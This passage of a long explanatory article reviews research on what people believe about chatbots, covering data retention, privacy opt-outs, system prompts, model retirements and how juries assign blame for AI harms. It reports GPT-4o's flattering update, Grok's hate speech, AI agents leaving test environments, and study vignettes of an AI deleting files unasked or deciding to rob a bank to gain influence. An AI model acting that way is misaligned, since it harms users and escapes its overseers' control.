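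Malki and colleagues came closest to a quiz when they asked about privacy settings. They designed screens for an invented chatbot with no brand, so that opinions of a particular company would not affect the answers. One screen had a switch that stopped the company from using chats for training. Participants chose the most likely result of turning it off:

- 54% thought that the company would stop training on their data, but that the model would keep what it had already learned.
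- 36% thought that the company would stop, and that the model would also lose what it had learned from them.
- 10% thought that the company would carry on regardless.

The first answer is correct. Some people may have guessed it, but few chose the third answer, which limits how many could have been guessing. If guessers were spread evenly over the three answers, at most about 30% of participants were guessing. At least 44% would then have known the right answer, and at least 26% would have believed that the model forgets.

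The mistake is understandable, since deleting a file from a computer normally removes its contents. But training makes small changes to a vast number of weights, and the company cannot pick out the changes that came from one conversation. To be certain of removing its influence, the company would have to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, but Malki and colleagues knew of no large-scale commercial use for language models. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic does not use deleted chats to train future Claude models, but their data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models.

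Even more people expected the model to lose the patterns it had learned from their chats after they deleted the chats. Asked when this would happen, 53% gave a time, most often "immediately", and 47% chose "never". The answer options may have raised the 53%, because five of the six implied that the model would eventually lose the patterns.

Eighty-eight percent expected the company to permanently erase the stored chats immediately or within days. Whether they are right depends on the product. The table shows the main rules for personal accounts, as the companies describe them.

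| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user deletes the chat sooner or changes the period | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Longer storage | Data already separated from the account for training; some data from banned accounts; data the law requires OpenAI to keep | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years | Training data with identifying details removed, up to 5 years; chats flagged for breaking the rules, up to 2 years |
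| Private mode | Temporary Chat: up to 30 days in most cases, no training | Temporary chat: 72 hours, no training | Incognito chat: no training |

"Within days" could be true of an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude conversation, which the company normally erases within 30 days. It is wrong for a Gemini conversation that a reviewer has read, because Google keeps a copy for up to three years. That copy is disconnected from the user's account, so it is not deleted when the user deletes the original. The 5% of participants who thought the company would never erase their chats were too pessimistic about the usual case, but all three companies have exceptions.

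The opt-out has exceptions too. If a Gemini user has turned off Keep Activity and then sends feedback on an answer, Google also receives the user's last 24 hours of chats. People may read those chats, and Google may use them to improve its services. Anthropic writes on its help page that it will not train on the chats of users who turn the training setting off. But ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety Review Override*, an outside summary of Anthropic's privacy policy, describes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review. If that summary is correct, a user who read only the help page would wrongly think that turning the setting off keeps all their chats out of training.

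Only 29% of Malki's participants knew that an opt-out existed, and 7% had used one. By contrast, 41% of Gumusel's participants thought they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but people often overestimate how much they will do about privacy. How the company presents the choice probably matters as well. Anthropic (2025) showed existing Claude users a pop-up about training and required them to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using the service. Every user who continued after that date had seen the question, though some may have clicked through without reading it.

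What people learn about one chatbot may not apply to another. For *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) inspected six services between November 2024 and January 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Each had its own rules and controls for viewing, editing, deleting and sharing data.

People were confused about stored conversations before these chatbots existed. In a 2019 survey by Nathan Malkin and colleagues, 116 owners of Amazon and Google smart speakers answered questions about recordings from their own devices. Almost half did not know that the company kept the recordings permanently and let owners review them. Very few had ever deleted a recording.

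### Medical confidentiality, police and courts

Seven of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed assumed that a health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protected what they told a chatbot. HIPAA restricts what certain healthcare organisations, and the businesses that handle data for them, may do with patients' information. It does not cover most general-purpose chatbots, even when someone uses one as a therapist.

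The participants reached this belief in different ways. One man reasoned that because the chatbot could draw on so much stored research, it must have "the same procedures and laws" at hand too. He seems to have confused the program's ability to describe a law with a company's obligation to obey it. A woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with every therapist she had seen, and supposed that ChatGPT's terms of use contained something similar. Another man felt that health information deserved the same protection whether he gave it to a counsellor or a chatbot. His answer is partly an opinion about what the law should be, which an interviewer can easily mistake for a belief about current law.

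Others were correct. One woman doubted that any law really protected her chats and thought they were more exposed than a conversation with a therapist. Seven of the 21 people made the mistake, but the sample is too small to estimate how common it is. All 21 had also chosen to discuss their mental health with a chatbot, which people may be more likely to do if they assume that the law protects them.

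Chats outside HIPAA still have some protection from the police. OpenAI's rules for government requests (2026) require US authorities to produce a search warrant or equivalent before the company hands over the content of chats. A subpoena can be enough for other account information. OpenAI may skip these steps if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It informs the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. The 93% of Malki's participants who thought the authorities could obtain chats as evidence were therefore right, though under these rules the police can't browse them at will.

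OpenAI can also contact the police without being asked. Its software scans conversations for signs of misuse and passes some to employees. In an earlier statement quoted by Al-Sibai, a writer for the news site Futurism, the company said it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

Such a case became public in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police alleged an 18-year-old had killed eight people, and that OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's account in June 2025. OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that reviewers then considered whether to refer the account to the police. The company closed the account but did not report it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter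 safety protocols*, OpenAI later promised more flexible criteria, and a vice president said the company would have reported the account under them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* uses firmer wording than "may refer" and says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

In Malki's scenario, the authorities obtained the chats for a criminal investigation. It did not include a company reading a conversation and calling the police itself, so the 46% who had heard of the scenario may not have known this could happen.

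Courts can demand chats as well. Patients in the United States can usually keep therapy conversations out of court, but TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that people should not count on this for a chatbot. A court can also override the rules on deletion. During a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumers' ChatGPT conversations, and the company suspended its standard retention practices while it challenged the order. Even users who correctly understood the 30-day rule would have been wrong about what happened to chats they deleted in that period.

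## How people think answers are produced, and whether companies can change them

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work. They weighted the sample to represent the country. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of the survey's public dataset, reports what people thought an AI does when it responds to a question:

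- 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database".
- 28% chose guessing the next words from patterns it has learned, which is correct.
- 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% chose a person in the background who writes each answer.

### How many people were guessing

Some of the 28% may have guessed correctly, but people who didn't know the answer were clearly not choosing at random. If a share *k* of respondents had known the answer and everyone else had chosen evenly among the four options, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.28, which gives *k* = 0.04, so only 4% would have known. Each wrong option would then have drawn 24%. In fact, 45% chose the database, almost twice that share, and the other two wrong options drew 21% and 6%.

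The same figures limit how many respondents could have been guessing. Only 6% chose the hidden person, so if guessers spread evenly over all four options, at most 24% of respondents were guessing. At least 22% would then have known the answer, and at least 39% would have believed in the database. If guessers instead ruled out the hidden person as absurd and spread evenly over the other three options, as many as 63% could have been guessing, and as few as 7% would have known the answer. Even then, at least 24% would have believed in the database. The survey therefore gives good evidence that the database idea is popular, but only a rough idea of how many people know what a chatbot does.

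Some of the 6% may have clicked carelessly. On an easier question about what chatbots do, 86% correctly chose writing and answering questions with text, but 5% chose controlling robots and 5% chose playing video games.

Respondents did somewhat better when asked how AI learns to write. 39% chose the correct answer, that it read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers wrote rules for how to write, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older people tended to choose the programmers' rules, which was a fair description of earlier chatbots. Someone can choose the correct answer and still believe that answers come from a database, by assuming that the AI stored everything it read.

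Frequent users and college graduates were more likely to know how AI learns. But regular users knew no more than others about how it answers. Of the regular users, 27% chose the correct option and 44% chose the database. Using a chatbot does not seem to correct this misconception, perhaps because users see only the finished text.

The database idea is also partly right, because the software around a language model can search the web. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), which presents a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, explains that the model itself does not store the texts it learned from and cannot look anything up in them. Someone who has watched a chatbot search the web might well choose the database, because the survey did not offer web search as an answer. The words "exact answer" would still be wrong, since the model writes a new text even when it works from search results.

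Another question was what it means for an AI to hallucinate. 51% knew that it means making things up, while 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions overwhelm it. The analysis concludes that half the public does not know that AI can invent things. That goes too far, because people who don't know this piece of jargon may still know that chatbots give false answers.

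Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 to say in their own words which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, and 3% said search engines. Pew did not ask how AI works, so this does not conflict with Searchlight's 45%. People can think of a chatbot first and still believe that it looks up its answers.

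Pew also found that 44% of Americans had heard a lot about AI chatbots, up from 28% in August 2024. About 18% were very or extremely confident in their ability to use one, which is more than a third of chatbot users. If Searchlight's results for regular users still hold, many of these confident people are wrong about how chatbots produce answers.

### Magic, searching and prediction

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 and had them draw how they thought the chatbot handled what they typed. Four treated the process as magic. One of them called it a black box and said she had never thought about it before.

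Eight imagined a "super searcher" that breaks the question into keywords, looks for them on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds. One of them thought fixed rules did the matching, and another thought humans helped produce the answers. This picture fits today's chatbots, which often search the web, better than it fitted ChatGPT in 2023.

Six people described what the researchers call a "stochastic parrot", a model that produces words one after another according to probability. This is the most accurate of the three explanations, and all six had a technical background.

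Zhang and colleagues also asked how ChatGPT improves over time. Eight people thought that it used their messages only to judge whether an answer had been good, and ten thought that the messages themselves became training material. The paper lists the participants who held each view, so the two sets of beliefs can be compared:

| Picture of how ChatGPT answers | People | Messages only help to judge answers | Messages become training material | Unclear |
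|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Super searcher | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stochastic parrot | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

(The nineteenth person thought that messages only help to judge answers, but gave no classifiable account of how ChatGPT produces them.)

The numbers are tiny, but the difference between the last two rows makes sense. Someone who thinks answers come from searching existing documents has no obvious reason to think that their own words are added to those documents. One super searcher, however, assumed that ChatGPT added users' conversations to its store of knowledge.

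Companies use ratings of answers to improve their models, but a model can also memorise parts of the conversations it trains on. People who thought that messages only help to judge answers were therefore half right. One woman with this belief could not see how a zip code in her question might affect a later answer. But one man had already typed a classmate's name into an AI coding tool and seen it fill in the classmate's school ID number.

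Two people believed that ChatGPT trained a personal model for each user. One of them hesitated to share her account, in case other people's questions made her model worse. In fact, OpenAI did not train separate models for individual users.

### A search engine that favours its owner

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in the Edge web browser. The participants, recruited at a London university and aged 25 on average, looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, then planned a weekend trip.

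Participants most often thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. That is close to the truth, because Copilot searches the web with Microsoft's Bing and the model bases its answer on the results. The screen gave participants a strong clue by displaying messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while they waited. Wang and colleagues likewise thought the Expedia logo had helped people understand where ChatGPT sent their hotel request.

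Participants then applied what they knew about search engines. They agreed that Copilot chose information by popularity, but they meant different things by "popularity", such as the top results on Google, the pages with the most visitors, or the claim repeated by the most sources. They also suspected that advertisers might pay for a place among the links, which they disliked.

Copilot sometimes linked to Microsoft's own sites. Many participants supposed that the company had programmed it to favour those sites, and most did not mind. "That's just basic business," one said. They assumed that a company can tilt answers in its own favour, and expected it to do so.

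Some evidence supports that expectation, though it concerns a different kind of bias. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators more than others. It also cites a February 2025 article in The Verge reporting that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation.

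### What each picture implies about control

If a chatbot looked up its answers in a database, the company could correct a wrong entry and know that nobody would see the error again. If it followed a script, the company could likewise change any line. If it worked like a search engine, the company could decide which pages come first but would not write them. We don't know whether people draw these conclusions. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people how the chatbot works and what the company could do about a wrong answer.

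A trained model has no stored entry for each answer that a company could correct. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes three stages at which a company can shape the answers. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection. In post-training, the company trains it further to influence how it behaves. When the model answers, the software can add material such as search results without changing the model.

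Post-training can matter more than size. In one comparison, people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a small model OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to answers from the much larger GPT-3. But this kind of training changes general tendencies, and the results can surprise the company. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter people so heavily that many found it unusable. OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage quickly, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that it reversed the update after a week. OpenAI could easily change the answers for everyone at once, but had more difficulty getting the behaviour it wanted.

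The system prompt, which a company can rewrite in minutes, is the closest thing to the script that 21% of Searchlight's respondents imagined. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) tracks the changes to Grok's published instructions in July 2025, when the chatbot adopted racist personas and produced hate speech. xAI blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt.

On 9 July, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a line with much the same meaning. On 15 July it removed a passage that allowed vulgarity, and told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI had to add an instruction, see how Grok's answers changed, and try again, whereas a line in a script would have fixed the output exactly.

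### What people believe about hidden instructions

Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 people about system prompts. Of these, 43% had known that such hidden instructions exist, 45% had suspected it, and 12% had been unaware. Nine in ten used AI at least weekly, so they were far more experienced with it than the general public. Respondents also learned from the question itself that the instructions exist, so some of the 45% may have decided only then that they had suspected it.

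Almost all participants (98%) saw benefits in system prompts, mainly safety and accuracy, and 84% saw risks. Participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks according to how much each worried them. Biased views received the most points, 16.4 on average. One person feared that companies would "manipulate the AI to give answers that would benefit the companies". Another worried that users would wrongly take the answers to be objective.

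Failures in operation received 12.6 points. People who worry about a company's hidden agenda assume that its instructions to the AI work, while people who worry about failures think they might not, so the two fears about control are nearly opposite. Some of those who saw no risks argued that the AI "understands the prompts quite well", but Grok's behavior during its week in July is a reason to doubt that.

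Most participants (89%) wanted at least some information about the instructions, and 55% wanted information when the company updates the system. Most (79%) also wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction.

### Reactions when a company alters a companion

People's reactions when a company changes its AI can reveal what they thought the company controlled. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that roughly half the users of Replika, an AI companion app, had designated their companion as a romantic partner. In 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, switched off erotic role play without notice because of concerns that children might see it. After an outcry, the company restored some of these features for paying users.

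*AI Gossip* (2025) quotes a user who compared the experience to being in love when "your partner got a damn lobotomy". In this comparison, the companion is a particular individual whom someone else has damaged. Other users felt betrayed by both the company and their Replika, as if the companion had some say in what happened.

Marketing may encourage this. Replika advertised a companion "who cares". *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) showed in an experiment that how language models are described to people influences what mental abilities they think the models have. The experiment did not measure beliefs about who controls the models.

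*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the update. Afterwards, users wrote more about grief and mental health problems, expressed more anger at the company and mentioned refunds more often. The study attributes this to users feeling that their companion was no longer the same being.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, a Harvard Business School paper, found that the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* calls this the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm people's mental health. The share rose fivefold, but to less than one post in 150. Comparing posts before and after the update also can't establish what caused the increase, as the Harvard paper acknowledges. Its researchers therefore added an experiment, but it used a hypothetical scenario.

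### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users of ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, reacted similarly when OpenAI withdrew one of its models. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

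Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described GPT-4o as a tool the writer depended on, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some people had named their chatbot, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

That user thought Rui's identity lay in the model. This is partly right, because the weights strongly affect how a chatbot writes. But a chatbot's character can also depend on the user's instructions, saved facts and earlier conversations, some of which could be copied to another model.

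People's beliefs about what a companion consists of may affect what they do when they lose it. Lai cites Jaime Banks's study of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while those who believed it could exist only in Soulmate were more likely to mourn it as dead. Few #keep4o posts described moving to another service, and people asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back instead. Lai suggests that many of them considered the model inseparable from OpenAI's service.

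These users were right that the company could restore the model. Words like "kill" and "death" suggest something more final than what happened, because removing a model from an app does not erase its weights. OpenAI still had GPT-4o's weights, so it could bring the model back in August.

Lai also found that 28% of the protest posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any way also mentioned rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of the others. The difference came mainly from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which used the language of rights. Lai interprets this as an association, not as proof that compulsion turned disappointed customers into campaigners. The two measures also overlap in meaning, since complaining about losing a choice is close to claiming a right to one. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

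*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period of the hashtag, with 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by topic and by the reasons people gave. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way it wrote, and 29% users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision. A post could count under two reasons. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2% were mainly about alternatives, which fits what Lai found in the first week.

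Neither study can show how ordinary ChatGPT users felt. People who post under a campaign's hashtag mostly support the campaign, and users who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the difference had little reason to post.

Comparable evidence about Grok is harder to find. Neumann and colleagues mention a backlash against its behaviour in July 2025, but their survey was about system prompts in general and did not measure how Grok's users explained the episode.

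### Noticing a change nobody announced

In 8% of the posts that Wu could classify, the main subject was changes to routing, safety mechanisms or other settings that people believed had made GPT-4o more rigid or less capable. Users can see when a company withdraws a model, but they could not see these settings, so they had to infer such changes from the answers.

Some of these suspicions had a basis. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it might send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. On 27 September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, includes a complaint from a user who said ChatGPT ignored their choice of model and used whichever one it felt like. ChatGPT could indeed override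 a user's choice, but the user described a rule set by the company as a whim of the software.

Users of companion apps had similar difficulties. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, one person asked whether character.ai had strengthened its filter that month. Several users did not understand the updates or the content rules, and could not reach anyone at the company to ask. Some switched to another companion app.

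A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a hidden change is hard to detect from a few conversations. Many of Seymour's participants believed that a chatbot would give the same answer later as long as its sources had not changed. Someone who believes this could mistake ordinary variation for a change made by the company. A user who knows that answers vary could just as easily dismiss a real change as chance.

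Researchers can avoid both errors by asking the same questions every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this for 30 days with several chatbots, including one from the French company Mistral. On 27 September 2026, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of its service. The most visible sign was the renaming of "incognito" mode to "Temporary chat".

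After the move to the new version, the answers from Mistral's chatbot changed far more than its interface did. The chatbot became more cautious in its judgements, and its comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long. All eight tracked measures shifted, and for five of them, every daily value after the move fell outside the earlier range. Mistral does not state which model runs in the new version, so even this test cannot show whether the company changed the model, its instructions or both.

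### Whether people think companies control their AI

People can believe that a company can change its chatbot without believing that it can make the chatbot behave as intended. One of Seymour's participants thought that Copilot had taken a side in a news story. The participant believed that Copilot isn't allowed to voice an opinion, so "he just sneaks in an article" that might share it. In this view, Microsoft makes the rules, but Copilot has its own opinions and gets around the rules to express them. Someone who thinks this could agree that the company controls the chatbot or that it doesn't, depending on how a survey worded the question.

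Pew's survey of February 2026 comes closest to measuring whether the general public thinks companies can control their AI, but it asked about trust. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% of Americans distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly, and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. The 59% could include both people who think a company has complete control over its AI and will use it for profit, and people who think the company means well but cannot predict what its AI will do.

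The figures also predate the incidents later in 2026 in which AI agents left their test environments. Those incidents could have made the second view more common. To tell the two views apart, a survey would need to ask separately whether a company could stop its AI from doing something harmful if it tried, and whether it would try.

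## Whom people hold responsible for what AI does

If one company's AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the question "Who is responsible?" could mean who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who should have prevented it, or who should pay. Surveys often ask only about "responsibility" and leave respondents to decide which of these it means.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The four answers can differ. In a story from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the owner of an online electronics store shares a web server with a neighbour who owns a restaurant. The store owner manages the server and ignores two emails advising him to label his files and use a free backup service. The restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website and gives it the server's password, without mentioning that his neighbour's files are there too. The AI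 finds the server full, assumes that old order records are useless and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the store, which loses $100,000.

The AI caused the loss most directly by deleting the files, but the loss also depended on the restaurant owner's request and the store owner's decision to keep everything on one unlabelled server. Before blaming someone for causing a loss, people usually want to know whether they meant harm or were careless. The store owner had promised to manage the server properly and could have prevented the loss by backing up his files. The company behind the AI could easily have made it ask before deleting anything, but in the story the company has no duty to check whose files they were.

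Someone who did nothing wrong may still have to pay for harm. Employers generally pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employers took care. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover AI products released from 9 December 2026, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Ordinary people also separate who should pay from who is responsible. In a study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, participants held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

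Prevention and blame are more closely connected. In a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, people first ask whether someone caused the harm and whether that person meant to. If the harm was unintentional, they ask whether the person should have prevented it and whether the person could have. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on 199 Americans, who read one-line facts about each party, answered these questions, and then divided the fault. When two parties had both contributed by accident, the one with more failures of prevention received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model was worse at predicting how much fault each party received. When participants gave the same answers about two parties, the shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs.

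### When the AI chooses how to act

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American participants from Prolific. Each participant read one story about an AI that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Participants gave each party separate ratings from 0 to 100 for how far it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen what happened.

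In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to rob a bank. On average, they rated the AI at 80 and the user at 42 for cause, and the AI at 78 and the user at 45 for blame. The differences are fairly large, equal to 0.78 and 0.66 standard deviations of the gap between each person's two ratings.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. About 160 people read one of three versions:

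| Story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets its own goal and decides to hack the bank | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The ratings changed a lot when the AI chose the method, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. People cared who had decided on the crime. In earlier research by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, when one human told another to do something harmful, people generally saw the person who did it as the cause. Here, when the user ordered the hack, people saw the user as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people did not think the AI was free to refuse.

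In the last version, the user told the AI only that he had promising political projects and wanted money for a campaign. The AI worked out that money would increase its own influence, and robbed the bank. This version had the most surprising result, because people still gave the user 49 points of blame on average. The ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35. Some people blamed him heavily and others hardly blamed him at all.

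The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a man hacked the bank. Comparing it with the second shows how people judge a human and an AI for the same act:

| Act | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering someone to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacking the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Telling someone to make money quickly | 50 | 26 |
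| Deciding alone to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

People were quite willing to blame an AI, but in every row they blamed a human 20 to 40 points more for doing the same thing.

### Adding the developer to the story

In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI, which the earlier stories had not mentioned. In the version where the user ordered the hack, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. People gave the developer 78 points of blame. They gave the user 88 and the AI 49, almost the same as without a developer.

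The result was different when the user had only asked for money. In this version, the developer had failed to test the AI properly. The table shows the average blame in four versions of the story:

| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45 | 78 | not mentioned |
| Second experiment, which adds the user's political plans | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| Fourth experiment, which adds a careless developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
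| Fifth experiment, which splits the AI into two parts | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (the tool that acts) | not mentioned |

Carro and Lagnado found that blame for the user was 13 points lower in the fourth experiment than in the second, a statistically significant difference. Blame for the AI was 5 points lower, which was not significant. They conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

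The evidence that the developer takes blame only from the user is weak. A direct test of whether the developer's presence affected the user's ratings more than the AI's was not significant. Besides adding the developer, the fourth experiment's story left out the user's political plans and said he had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. The first experiment is a better comparison because its story differs only in the final paragraph, where the fourth introduces the developer and the shopping trip. Compared with the first experiment, blame fell by 9 points for the user and 10 for the AI, so whether the developer seems to take blame only from the user depends on which experiment is used as the baseline.

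The fifth experiment is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. It added no human and described the AI as a language model that plans and a tool that carries out the plan, but people blamed the user less than in any other version.

The ratings of foresight suggest another explanation: people may blame the user less when he seems less able to foresee the hack. They rated his ability to foresee it at 38 in the first experiment, 25 when the story included a careless developer, and 18 when the AI was split in two. He had less reason to expect the failure if experts could have predicted it only by testing the AI, or if the robbery involved technical steps he never saw. A man who orders a robbery knows what he wants, which would explain why the developer's carelessness did not reduce his blame. This explanation fits all the results, but the researchers did not test it, and each experiment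 had different participants.

### Dividing fault among the parties

Participants in those experiments could give everyone 100 points of blame, but when a jury divides fault in percentages, the shares must add up to 100%. An AI cannot receive a share in an American court because it is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay damages.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors in two of four stories each. Participants first learned what counts as legally relevant fault: a careful party would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened if the party had done so, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that developed and deployed it.

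Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks on both stories they read, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. About 40% blamed the AI for leaking a manuscript, and 37% for deleting a store's files. Only 16% blamed it in a story about a fake kidnapping, where the scammer might have used a recording from a different program. In another story, 10% blamed it after a man fasted despite a kidney condition. A friend had advised him to fast, and the AI's diet plan was safe and told people with kidney problems to see a doctor.

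The researchers then told the participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. The manuscript story shows what could happen to the AI's share. An author emails his unpublished novel to friends as an ordinary PDF, although his publisher had advised him to consider a view-only link. One friend, an editor, uploads it to an AI to get feedback. The company trains the AI on the upload, strangers get long excerpts out of it and post them online, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. Three jurors happened to give the same first answer, then went different ways:

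| | Author | Company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the company all 15 points. Juror B split them among the author, the company and the editor in proportion to what each already had, so the author's share rose from 10% to 12%, the company's from 40% to 47%, and the editor's from 35% to 41%. Juror C gave the author 15 more points and the editor 10 more, and took 10 away from the company.

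Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. How often it happened depends on what they compare the second answer with. If the company should take the AI's whole share, as an employer might for an employee, jurors B and C both leaked blame, and leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If the other shares should instead grow in proportion, only juror C leaked blame, and leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This count excludes two answers that had given the AI all the fault, which left no other shares to scale up. The lower figure is better evidence that people moved blame towards the victim or user, because the higher one also counts people who left the balance between the other three parties unchanged.

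Even the lower figure may include people who changed their minds for other reasons. Every participant learned that the AI could not be at fault, so no group answered twice without this information. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the changes, because the researchers reminded people of their first answers.

### Liability cliffs

The differences between the three jurors would change how much the author could recover in court. Many legal rules reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault, so the author could claim up to $90,000 under juror A's verdict, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's. If each defendant pays only its own share and the editor has no money, the author gets only the company's share, which is $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000 respectively.

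Under some rules, the amount owed jumps at a certain percentage of fault, which Nguyen and colleagues call a liability cliff. One such rule may make a defendant with at least 51% of the fault pay everything the victim is owed. If the editor had no money, this rule would raise what the company pays under juror A's verdict from $55,000 to $90,000, but leave it at $47,000 under B's and $30,000 under C's. Another rule denies compensation to any victim who is even 1% at fault, so the author would get nothing under any of the three verdicts.

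Jurors who know about a cliff could adjust their findings of fault to get the payment they want. To test this, the researchers taught some participants one of four rules with a cliff and the others rules without one. All of them then divided the fault again, using a calculator that showed the result in dollars. Few answers moved across a line, only 10 of 258 under a rule with a cliff and 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Across all four rules, teaching people about the cliff raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the line by about 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

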